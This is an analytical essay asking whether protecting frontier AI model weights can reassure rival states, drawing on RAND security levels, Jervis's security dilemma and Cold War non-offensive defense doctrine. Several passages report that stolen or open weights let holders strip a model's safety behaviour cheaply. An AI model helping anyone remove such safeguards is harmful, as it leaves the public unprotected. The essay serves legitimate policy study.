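# Whether protecting a dual-use AI model can be purely defensive

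## What are model weights, and why do defensive measures alarm rivals?

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a huge set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. AI companies therefore guard their weights, and many AI security specialists want much stronger protection, enough to keep out a hostile state's intelligence services.

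Scholars of international relations have long worried that a step one state takes for its own safety can leave another state less safe. This worry might apply to protecting frontier models, because they are dual-use, meaning they have both military and civilian uses. Whether it does depends partly on what the protective measures guard.

### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

"Model weights" is a casual name for all of a model's trainable parameters, as two researchers who helped write the best-known study of the subject told SecurityWeek in 2024. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices stored mostly in data centers, though some researchers at the time still kept copies on their laptops. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

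Most of a model's cost comes before its weights exist. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Newer models have long since overtaken these two, but the gap between training and running costs explains the appeal of theft. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of all the chips, data and research that went into training, without paying for them.

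The thief also gets a model that its developer can't supervise. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch what users ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The best evidence of what can happen to such a copy comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, tested several of these models with her team and described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that organizations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behavior. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model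 would be in much the same position.

According to RAND's 2024 study, someone who has the weights also needs chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is hard to keep secret because an engineer can remember it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Those requirements seem to be enough for someone who wants to ask a stolen model a few questions. A state that wants to run thousands of copies needs many chips, software that spreads a file of several terabytes across them, and engineers who can keep the system running.

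A thief also needs engineers to build the next model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a developer two years later needs an eighth of the computing power for the same result. A thief can learn some of the techniques behind a model from its weights, but not all of them, so without its own engineers it has only a model that quickly becomes outdated.

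Stealing model weights, unlike stealing a tank, means making a copy, so the owner's model keeps running and the owner may not notice the theft. But the owner permanently loses exclusive possession of the model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

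### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out how well a laboratory would have to guard its weights. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees and sending soldiers to seize the building. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each could withstand.

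| Level | What the protection can likely stop | Who might mount such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can repeat over 100 times a year |
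| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because an attacker with a state's resources will probably know of flaws in some layers that the defender doesn't. RAND used weaker wording for the top level, saying that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most such operations. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power that made the weights a priority.

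RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turns the middle level into a checklist of 262 security controls, which its researchers adapted from a catalogue that the US government's standards institute maintains. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. Outsiders cannot easily tell how laboratories measure up to the checklist. Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025, now well over a year old, was that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind.

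An SL3 laboratory could stop a criminal gang and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, assumes a far more capable attacker, comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Only sealed-off groups of machines inside it, called weight enclaves, handle the weights directly, and they run only code that the laboratory has already tested and signed. Each enclave stays within a single building. The buildings follow the American standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals, and staff with access to the most sensitive areas undergo deep vetting and work in pairs.

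The draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take a long time. If the only line out carries 100 kilobytes a second, it can still transmit a great deal of text, but a thief with complete control of it would need more than seven months to send out two terabytes of weights. The experts whom RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that barely interfered with ordinary work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely disruptive.

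In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company could now use proven technology to build an SL5 data center that only runs finished models, provided its users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted access. Training models at SL5 is harder. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limits they propose may rule out training a model across several sites, and they aim to make SL5 an option for laboratories by 2028 or 2029. They also doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help. If they are right, an SL5 laboratory would look to outsiders more like a government installation than a well-secured company.

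### Theft and sabotage are different problems

Theft protection guards against someone copying the weights, such as an engineer who puts them on a drive and sells it to a foreign intelligence service. The company's model would still work exactly as before, but the foreign service would have it too. Sabotage protection guards against attacks that stop the company from running its model, such as the same service cutting the cooling to the company's data center. Nobody would gain a copy of the weights from such an attack.

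RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft. Thiergart and colleagues also cover sabotage, and note that the standard a building must meet depends on whether its owner is worried about theft, sabotage, or both. Guards and staff vetting help against both. Other measures help against only one, and some work against each other. A cap on outgoing data makes theft harder but doesn't help if a saboteur disables a data center's cooling. A spare copy of the weights at a second site lets the owner recover from an attack, but it also gives thieves another target, and RAND lists less secure copies among the routes they could use. At SL5, RAND puts secrecy first and forbids any backup method for recovering a lost encryption key.

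The motives for theft and sabotage also differ. A rival whose own model is just as good has little to gain from stealing weights. Thiergart argues that it may have more reason than before to attempt sabotage, especially if AI systems come to do much of the research that produces their successors. In her view, a laboratory that lost even weeks at that stage might never catch up. She admits that nobody knows how long a delay would be decisive. If she is right, closing the gap between two countries may not make their laboratories safe from each other.

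### The security dilemma

A state's efforts to protect itself can alarm its neighbors even when it plans no attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains this problem, which is known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people. But no authority above states enforces the law, and a government that is content with its borders today cannot promise that its successors will be. A state therefore has to consider what its neighbor could do as well as what its neighbor currently intends, and many of the things a neighbor does to feel safe add to what it could do.

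Defensive measures can alarm a rival even when neither side wants war. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open. Any fleet that could do that could also raid another country's coast, stop its shipping and cut off its colonies. British leaders saw Germany's new battleships as a threat, and often overlooked that their own fleet had long threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

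According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to defend one's own. Suppose, as a made-up example, that defense is strong enough for half a unit of new arms to offset each unit the other side adds. If one state adds ten units, its neighbor adds five, the first state adds two and a half, and the additions shrink until the race ends at about twenty units in total. If offense has the advantage and offsetting one unit takes two, the responses rise to twenty, forty and eighty units and keep growing. An offensive advantage also rewards striking first, which makes any crisis more dangerous.

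The other variable is distinguishability, or whether an outsider can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. When outsiders can, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Jervis saw the essence of defense as keeping the other side out of one's territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this but cannot enter enemy territory. His clearest examples are fortifications, systems that warn of an attack, and Russia's choice of a different railway gauge. Advocates of non-offensive defense later tried to build whole armies that could defeat an invasion but visibly could not launch one.

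Even forts can threaten other countries, as Jervis acknowledged. Hitler built a line of them, as the French did. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once the western fortifications were ready, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer march into Germany and would change their foreign policies. Although the forts could not move, they threatened countries on the far side of Germany because those countries had been counting on France to be able to attack.

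Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

- **Offense has the advantage and looks the same as defense.** A state that wants only safety buys the same arms as an aggressor and has reason to use them first. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to this.
- **Defense has the advantage, but outsiders cannot tell it from offense.** The dilemma persists in a milder form, because each state gains more safety from its arms than its neighbors lose. He considered this the usual condition in history.
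- **Offense has the advantage, but outsiders can tell it from defense.** There need be no dilemma, since peaceful states can choose recognizably defensive arms and an aggressor's preparations give warning. Attack may still pay, so states have to watch one another closely.
- **Defense has the advantage and outsiders can recognize it.** States are doubly safe. On the weapons alone, Jervis placed the Europe of the 1900s here, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Its leaders believed the opposite and acted on the belief.

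A vault for model weights appears to be purely defensive, like the least threatening kind of fort, because it keeps people out and cannot cross a border. The model inside may be useful to an army, but the walls, the guards and the cap on outgoing data are not, so it is unclear why a rival would object to them.

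## How was non-offensive defense meant to reassure a rival?

In the 1980s, some European researchers, politicians and soldiers tried to design whole armies that would not alarm neighboring countries. Their idea went by several names, including "defensive defense" and "non-provocative defense". Møller (1996), a Danish peace researcher who says he invented the name "non-offensive defense", treats an army with no offensive strength as the goal. Because real armies rarely reach it, he also counts a state as moving toward non-offensive defense whenever it builds up its defensive strength and cuts its offensive strength.

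The Western NATO alliance and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact kept huge armies in divided Germany, and each planned to answer an attack by striking deep into the other's territory. An army built for that looks much like one built for invasion, so each side had reason to fear a surprise attack and, in a crisis, some reason to strike first. NATO had fewer tanks and counted on being able to use nuclear weapons if it was losing. In 1988, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran a special section called *Defense without aggression*, which presented new proposals for non-offensive defense as a possible way to reduce NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons.

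Møller credits the West German researcher Horst Afheldt with inventing the doctrine. Afheldt wanted an army that would not threaten the other side into striking first. It would also offer no targets worth hitting, because very small units would be scattered across the whole country. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung emphasized range, since weapons that cannot travel far or destroy much are useful mainly on one's own soil.

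According to Dietrich Fischer's *Lessons from Munich and Sarajevo* (1990), Europe's governments before 1914 believed in winning by quick and decisive action, and an assassination set off a general war. Chamberlain may have thought he had learned from that when he gave way to Hitler at Munich. In theory, an army that is hard to beat but cannot invade anyone would avoid both mistakes.

### Boserup's criterion

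Anders Boserup supplied the doctrine's test of success. Spencer and Johansen (1985), in *Nonprovocative Defence*, introduced him as a Copenhagen sociology professor with considerable influence on the Danish government. Arms negotiators usually aimed for parity, meaning equal forces on both sides. According to a summary by the Canadian organization Science for Peace, Boserup thought parity had little to do with stability. What matters is whether each side's defense is stronger than the other side's offense, a condition known as mutual defensive superiority:

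A's defense > B's offense, and B's defense > A's offense.

Suppose state A has a defensive strength of 120 and an offensive strength of 60, while state B has 110 and 70. These units are made up, and a real tank brigade would add to both defense and offense. Each state's defense exceeds the other's offense by 50, so neither can expect to win by attacking. If both states instead had a defense of 80 and an offense of 100, they would be equally strong, but each could overrun the other.

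The criterion also implies that a neighbor should worry about increases in offense, not defense. B is just as safe if A raises its defense from 120 to 150, so it has no need to respond. But if A raises its offense from 60 to 115, B can no longer be sure of holding out, whatever A intends. B could then restore its safety by adding to its own defense, without threatening A. In an ordinary arms race, neither side restores its safety this way, because each answers the other's offensive weapons with more of its own.

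A third state makes this harder. If C has a defense of 40 and an offense of 60, A still satisfies the criterion toward B, but A's offense of 60 is enough to overrun C. Møller admits that a large country needs long-range mobility just to cover its own territory, and that this mobility gives it some ability to invade small neighbors. B and C could also combine their offenses into 130, which exceeds A's defense. Conetta (1995), in *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture*, points out that when several states each try to balance against all the others, the competition has no natural stopping point. He thinks defensive armies ease both problems but cannot always solve them, so some states would still need alliances or an international force.

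This assumes that a state can build a strong defense without building a strong offense. Møller thinks it usually can. Defenders can prepare the ground, store supplies and train where they will fight. They also save money by not buying the transport and long-range weapons that an invasion needs. He cites the rule of thumb that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength, but warns that it applies to single engagements, not whole wars, and fails when the attacker takes the defender by surprise.

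### The spider in the web

The most detailed design came from the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, which Lutz Unterseher chaired in Bonn. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes how it would work for the land forces defending West Germany. The "web" would consist of 450 infantry battalions, about 300,000 West German soldiers, spread across the country in small teams. Each unit would hold its own patch of territory, with several fortified positions, minefields, mortars and weapons that fire automatically. Sensors and mines would cover the border, and the web would grow denser further inside the country.

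The "spiders" would be 150 mobile battalions, 70 of them West German and the rest from NATO allies. Some would have tanks for concentrated counterattacks, and others would have light armored vehicles or antitank weapons. With their artillery and supply troops, they would total about 200,000 soldiers. Counting reserves and guards for the rear, the West German part of the plan needed 800,000 troops in wartime, about 200,000 fewer than existing plans required.

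The design was mainly meant to stop a blitzkrieg, a fast armored offensive that depends on momentum. The web would slow the attackers everywhere and push them to concentrate their forces, which the spiders would then isolate and break up. Decoys and randomly placed obstacles would keep the invading commander uncertain, and the defenders would confront the attackers with new problems while they were still working out earlier ones.

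The spiders are harmless to a neighbor because they depend on the web. They would get most of their information and communications through its underground cables, their supplies from its hidden depots, and their cover from its obstacles and electronic jamming. All of this is fixed in West Germany, so a tank battalion that crossed the border would leave its fuel, its communications and much of its protection behind. The design can therefore include a limited number of dangerous weapons without threatening a neighbor.

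West Germany never adopted the plan, so no war has tested it. A rival would also still have reason to worry, because a government that owns tank battalions could later buy the trucks and mobile radios they lack. Conetta concedes that defensively organized forces can still launch small attacks across a border. He considers such an attack risky and inefficient, but thinks it might succeed against a much weaker neighbor, especially if the attacker wanted only a limited gain.

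### Gorbachev's cuts

The doctrine may have won over the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who would be its most powerful convert. On December 7, 1988, he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for the West to do the same (Gorbachev, 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*). He would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. The divisions that stayed would become "unambiguously defensive". The text in the Los Angeles Times (1988) also lists total cuts of 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union.

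American intelligence checked these promises nine months later. The figures below come from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989).

| Planned Soviet cut | Promised | US estimate of progress by September 1, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300, after Moscow added cuts in Poland | Up to 2,800 |
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
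| Tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 | About 1,600 |
| Artillery from the Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | 530 |

The Council judged that the withdrawal was real and that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe would lose much of their offensive power. Soviet spokesmen had said the army would destroy the tanks it withdrew, but it was instead moving many of them to units and bases inside the Soviet Union, so the wider region had lost fewer tanks than Eastern Europe alone. The army was also giving more artillery to the divisions that stayed. The Council expected the army to become smaller and organized for defense, but still able to mount smaller offensives.

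Even the full cuts would have left the West outnumbered. A British minister estimated in Parliament that they would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery from about three to one to about two and a half to one, but he still called them an important and welcome first step (Hansard, 1988). Washington was slower to respond. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2018) show how much the speech surprised American officials and how reluctant the incoming Bush administration was to meet Gorbachev even halfway. Outsiders could see the tanks leave, but many took longer to believe that Soviet policy had changed.

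The theorists behind the doctrine may have influenced these cuts. In *Pleasant Lunches* (2018), Unterseher recalls his dealings with Soviet analysts and diplomats before the speech. His American colleague Charles Knight later tried to trace where the ideas went. According to Knight's *Beyond pleasant lunches* (2026), a Soviet embassy attaché took Unterseher to lunch in January 1987 and asked for his unpublished papers. In Moscow, Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of an institute that advised the Soviet leadership, followed the Western debate closely. The historian Matthew Evangelista interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him. Kokoshin and a Soviet general, Valentin Larionov, also contributed a chapter to *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (Boserup and Neild, 1990).

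The evidence is weaker closer to Gorbachev. Knight could not establish who in Moscow had asked for the papers, and he found no clear evidence that Kokoshin or Larionov briefed Gorbachev in person. He also discloses that he is Unterseher's friend and collaborator. Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own for cutting the army, which by Knight's account took 15 to 25 percent of Soviet economic output. The National Intelligence Council also saw economic motives, along with a wish to make the West feel less threatened and relax its defense efforts.

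By then the general aim had spread beyond peace researchers. The editorial *The nonoffensive D word* quoted the conservative West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, who went to Moscow that October hoping for a Europe in which neither side could launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. There is good evidence that the doctrine reached Soviet advisers, but much weaker evidence that it caused the cuts. It may have had more effect on which forces were cut. A government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded any divisions, but Gorbachev singled out tanks and river-crossing units, which matter most to an invader. In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other weapons useful for large offensives, though the Warsaw Pact was already collapsing.

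### Lost ground, ambiguous weapons and distant allies

Critics objected that an army unable to attack lets the enemy choose where and when to fight, and cannot retake lost territory. Grin and Unterseher answered that defenders can take the initiative without crossing a border, by forcing the invader to fight on ground they have prepared. The spiders would counterattack inside West Germany. The plan ruled out a counteroffensive into Warsaw Pact territory, which Grin and Unterseher thought would risk nuclear retaliation anyway.

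That answer works only while the defenders still hold enough of their own country to fight from. Once an invader has overrun the whole country, as Iraq did to Kuwait in 1990, somebody has to attack to drive it out, unless sanctions work. Conetta calls this the "Kuwait scenario" and admits that sanctions might take years. He suggests that defensive states pool some of their mobile units and aircraft for such an attack. A global agency would control some of the essential parts of an invasion force, such as long-distance transport and mobile communications, so that no single state could easily assemble one. No such agency exists, so the doctrine still has this gap.

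Another objection is that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. An invading army needs antitank missiles and air defenses to protect its columns, and a defending army needs tanks to drive invaders out. Møller agrees, but insists that the doctrine never depended on sorting weapons this way. Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, and Møller argues that the answer depends on the whole force, including its supplies, training and plans. It also depends on the neighbor. In Møller's example, Vietnam could mount an offensive against Cambodia but not against China.

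Møller's reply makes the doctrine more plausible but harder to verify, because an army's fuel supply, training and war plans take much longer to study than its tanks, which a satellite can photograph. One proposed solution was to leave out one component that every invasion needs, such as river-crossing equipment. It wouldn't matter how threatening the rest of the army looked, as long as outsiders could check that this component was still missing.

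Non-offensive defense is most seriously limited for states with allies and interests far from home, because an army that cannot leave its own territory cannot rescue an ally. In his 1995 paper about the United States, Conetta's first answer was that non-offensive defense and global military power are incompatible. Taken literally, the doctrine would require the United States to give up most of its ability to send forces abroad and probably to shrink its military to less than a third of its Cold War size.

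He then argued against doing so quickly. American allies had planned their own defenses around American help, and if that help disappeared, they might rearm in ways that alarmed their neighbors. Even some adversaries might be uneasy, because a great power restrains its friends. Conetta thinks the decline of Soviet influence in the Persian Gulf probably contributed to Iraq's decision to invade Kuwait.

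He proposed instead that the United States specialize in helping allies defend themselves. It could send reconnaissance equipment, artillery, mine-laying equipment, air defenses and light infantry with antitank weapons. These units could come only with the host country's consent, and they would depend on its web and spiders. If an offensive became necessary, it would follow a separate defensive phase and a pause for diplomacy.

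This is an ingenious extension of the original design, but it gives up one of the doctrine's attractions, which was that West Germany could have built its web without waiting for anyone else. Under Conetta's proposal, the United States can change completely only as other countries build defenses that American units can join. A great power in that position would keep much of its offensive strength for years, and its rivals would have to take its intentions partly on trust.

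### Nuclear weapons and factories

A web of infantry protects towns and farmland, which threaten nobody. Proponents of non-offensive defense also had to decide what to do about nuclear weapons, which are themselves a threat. Møller wanted as few of them as possible, in the hands of as few states as possible, though he did not call for their immediate abolition. He also wanted each nuclear power to leave the other's ability to retaliate intact. On this reasoning, protecting a weapon of mass destruction can be reassuring, because a state that knows its missiles will survive an attack, for example in hardened silos, has less reason to fire them early. The argument assumes that both sides have such weapons and that neither can use them to disarm the other.

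Møller went further and suggested that nuclear powers might not need finished weapons. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and he thought this knowledge might be enough to deter an attack. Some other advocates of the doctrine favored "recessed deterrence", in which a state keeps the ability to build nuclear weapons in reserve. Supporters disagreed about whether the state would first have to test a weapon or stockpile components. In either version, a state with a visibly defensive army would keep a hidden ability to become far more dangerous. Møller considered that benign, but a neighbor without the same knowledge might disagree.

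Civilian industry raises a similar question, since a factory that makes tractors may later be able to make tanks. The discussion of industry, however, was mostly about converting arms factories to civilian production. In his UN speech, Gorbachev offered to draw up plans for converting two or three arms factories as an experiment, and to publish what the Soviet Union learned. Conetta did worry about states rebuilding their offensive power. His proposed limits on the arms trade would have required countries that bought defensive weapons to give up certain offensive ones, including any they could make at home. Møller noted that governments tend to compare their own standing forces with everything an opponent could mobilize, so a large industrial neighbor can look threatening even when its army is small.

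Møller also saw a danger in forces that a state has set aside but could bring back. Some proposals would have moved tanks away from the border or stored weapons separately from their ammunition. This makes a surprise attack harder in calm times, but in a crisis, a government that moves its tanks forward again to defend itself may appear to be preparing an invasion. He concluded that it might be safer to keep the units capable of attack ready to fight near their defensive positions, and to send the plainly defensive ones home.

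### Four conditions

The doctrine can reassure a rival only under certain conditions, the first being that the army isn't protecting a weapon. The web guards West German territory, and making that territory harder to conquer doesn't make it more dangerous to Moscow. Guarding a weapon can make the owner more dangerous, because the weapon remains available for use. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem only when both sides can retaliate.

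The defense must also be tied to a place. Bunkers, buried cables and local depots help defend the area they are in but are useless for an invasion, and the spiders stay harmless because they depend on these fixed installations. Conetta's units for helping allies are less tied to one place, so he makes them depend on the host country's defenses instead.

Outsiders must also be able to see what kind of defense it is. American analysts could count tanks and divisions, so foreign governments did not have to take Gorbachev's word for the withdrawals. The analysts had more trouble finding out what happened to the equipment afterward, which affected how easily the Soviet army could bring it back.

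Finally, turning the defense into an offense must take a long time. In the example, A's offense of 60 is no danger to B's defense of 110. If A needed three years to raise its offense to 115, B would have time to notice the new transport and supply units and strengthen its own defenses. If A needed only three weeks, B would have to prepare for an offense of 115 from the start.

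## Why might the same reasoning fail for a frontier AI model?

West Germany's proposed web of infantry would have protected towns and farmland, whereas an SL5 data center would protect an AI model's weights, which may help their owner attack somebody. A critic can therefore accept that neither the infantry nor the data center could cross a border and still argue that the doctrine doesn't cover the data center.

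### The objection step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Non-offensive defense reassures a rival only if the thing it guards gives its owner no means of attack.
2. The weights of a frontier model may give their owner such a means.
3. Protecting the weights leaves them with their owner and keeps them from the rival.
4. Protection can therefore threaten the rival, even if no single protective measure is offensive.

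The opening premise is slightly too strong. Boserup's criterion allows each state some offensive strength, and even hardened missile silos can be reassuring when both sides have them. A more careful premise is that a rival can relax if the protected asset doesn't make the owner's offense stronger than the rival's defense, or if the rival has an equivalent. A frontier model could still fail this test if it were powerful enough to tip that balance and only one side had it.

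The claim about frontier weights is the most uncertain part, so it is worded with "may". Some people who favor strong protection are much more confident. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. One of them, a former cyber intelligence operator, thought "dual-use" was too polite a term for superintelligence, because "it'll be a weapon for all intents and purposes". Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than humans at all tasks, so his remark is a prediction about future systems.

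The statement about protection has a gap, because the owner, A, keeps its model whether or not a thief copies it. If A's model frightens B, it should frighten B just as much without protection. Protection changes only whether B has the model too. To object to the protection itself, a critic has to show either that B would be safer with a copy or that protection makes A more dangerous.

The lock could make A more dangerous by letting it build something it would otherwise put off. Harris and Harris want the United States to make progress toward a superintelligence it can control, but "only after we have secured it", because otherwise faster American research will help China at least as much. A developer that follows this advice will have good security before it trains the most dangerous model, and so will have one less reason not to train it. Whether B would be safer with a copy is harder to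 say and depends on what the model can do.

### A vault and the four conditions

The doctrine reassures a rival best when the defenders aren't protecting a weapon. A frontier model differs from a missile in that most of its users want help with ordinary work, but the same weights that correct a customer's code may be able to find holes in another country's software. Both abilities are in the same file, so A can't protect the civilian ones without also protecting the military ones.

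A model can be useful elsewhere without leaving its vault, even though the vault itself seems to meet the condition that the defense stay tied to a place. An SL5 weight enclave is confined to one building, which makes it even less mobile than a network of bunkers. But a line limited to 100 kilobytes a second, slow enough that stealing the weights would take months, can still carry over eight gigabytes of text a day, as much as several thousand books. That is plenty for attack software, weapon designs or instructions to agents abroad. The model's answers work just as well across the border, unlike the spiders in West Germany's web.

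Outsiders could probably see that a large project existed. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to be hidden from adversaries. But satellite photos of a data center can't show what the model inside can do or who gives it instructions.

Better protection makes it even harder for a foreign government to judge whether a model is being used for military work. Harris and Harris want the data centers far from cities, where adversaries would find them harder to observe, and they worry that municipal records could reveal sensitive details. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposes a classification system that would treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they also remove much of the evidence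 a foreign government could use. Outsiders could check that an army had no river-crossing equipment, but it isn't obvious what an AI model would have to lack to give them the same assurance.

The last condition was that any change from defense to offense would be slow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, claims that a government could deploy a new military capability "weeks, not years" after a model reached it. Anthropic was arguing for policies to keep China behind, so it had an interest in making the danger sound immediate. The paper also concedes that a country with a slightly weaker model could gain the advantage by adopting it faster, which implies that adoption takes work. But if the estimate of weeks is right, B has to plan from the start for everything A's model might add.

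### A and B with a model

In the earlier example, each state's defense exceeded the other's offense by 50. Now suppose A trains a model that adds 60 to its holder's offense. A second version also adds 60 to its holder's defense. If B steals a copy, it gets the same benefits as A.

| What the model adds | Who has it | A's defense and B's offense | B's defense and A's offense | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
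| Nothing (no model) | Nobody | 120 and 70 | 110 and 60 | Neither |
| 60 to offense | Only A | 120 and 70 | 110 and 120 | B |
| 60 to offense | Both | 120 and 130 | 110 and 120 | Both |
| 60 to offense and 60 to defense | Only A | 180 and 70 | 110 and 120 | B |
| 60 to offense and 60 to defense | Both | 180 and 130 | 170 and 120 | Neither |

If the model helps only with attack, stealing it doesn't protect B, because A's offense of 120 still exceeds B's defense of 110. The theft only makes A vulnerable too. B might hope that the threat of retaliation would restrain A, but each side would also have a reason to strike first. By Boserup's criterion, A's lock keeps A safe without making B any less safe.

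The result is different if the model also helps with defense. B is exposed while only A has the model. A stolen copy would make both states safe again, with the same margins of 50 they started with, so the lock keeps B in danger.

The numbers needn't be 60. Let the model add *x* to offense and *y* to defense. B's margin of safety is its defense minus A's offense:

- If only A has the model: 110 − (60 + *x*) = 50 − *x*
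- If both have it: (110 + *y*) − (60 + *x*) = 50 + *y* − *x*

By keeping the model from B, A denies B *y* of safety, the amount the model would have added to B's defense. A's margin is 50 + *y* while it alone holds the model and 50 + *y* − *x* once B has a copy, so a theft would reduce A's margin by *x*. Both governments could therefore want only safety and still disagree about whether A should secure the model, because A wants to avoid losing *x* and B wants to gain *y*.

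The more a model helps its holder defend itself, the more B loses by not having it, so being good at defense can make a model more alarming. Anthropic reports that with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, which is clearly a defensive use. If a country lacks such a model and its rival has one, the country must search its own software for holes slowly, while the rival can search that same software quickly.

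But B will usually have a model of its own. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Suppose A's model adds 60 to both A's offense and defense, while B's model adds 50 to both of B's. B's defense is then 160 against A's offense of 120, and A's defense is 180 against B's offense of 120. A's lead has shifted the balance, but both states are safe, B by a margin of 40 and A by 60. B would be exposed only if A's gain in offense exceeded B's gain in defense by more than 50.

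### Criminals, terrorists and other omissions

The example's biggest omission is non-state actors. A terrorist group has no territory to defend and doesn't need to overrun anyone, so it could do great harm with far less than 60 units of offense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this threat a large part of his case for security in *Situational Awareness*, his influential June 2024 essay series. He warned that a terrorist or rogue state with stolen weights could bypass all the developer's built-in safety measures.

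A theft by B would add to this danger, because criminals would then have two places to steal from. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing the model to criminals in any year. If the leaks are independent, adding a second holder raises the yearly chance of a leak from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. B's own citizens would be among the possible victims, so B has to weigh this risk against whatever a copy would add to its defense.

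B therefore has good reason to want A's model well protected, up to a point. If A stops at SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders, B gets most of the benefit of keeping criminals out and may still be able to steal the model. Going on to SL5 mainly adds protection against states, including B. But B may also fear what some other state would do with the weights, and A can't keep out every other state's intelligence service without also keeping out B's.

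The assumption that B gets the full 60 from a copy is also generous, because B still needs chips to run the model. Two American senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026 that stealing the weights would be less like stealing a blueprint than like taking the finished product (盧, 2026, *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*, in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*). That is true of the file, but it leaves out the computing power needed to use it. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

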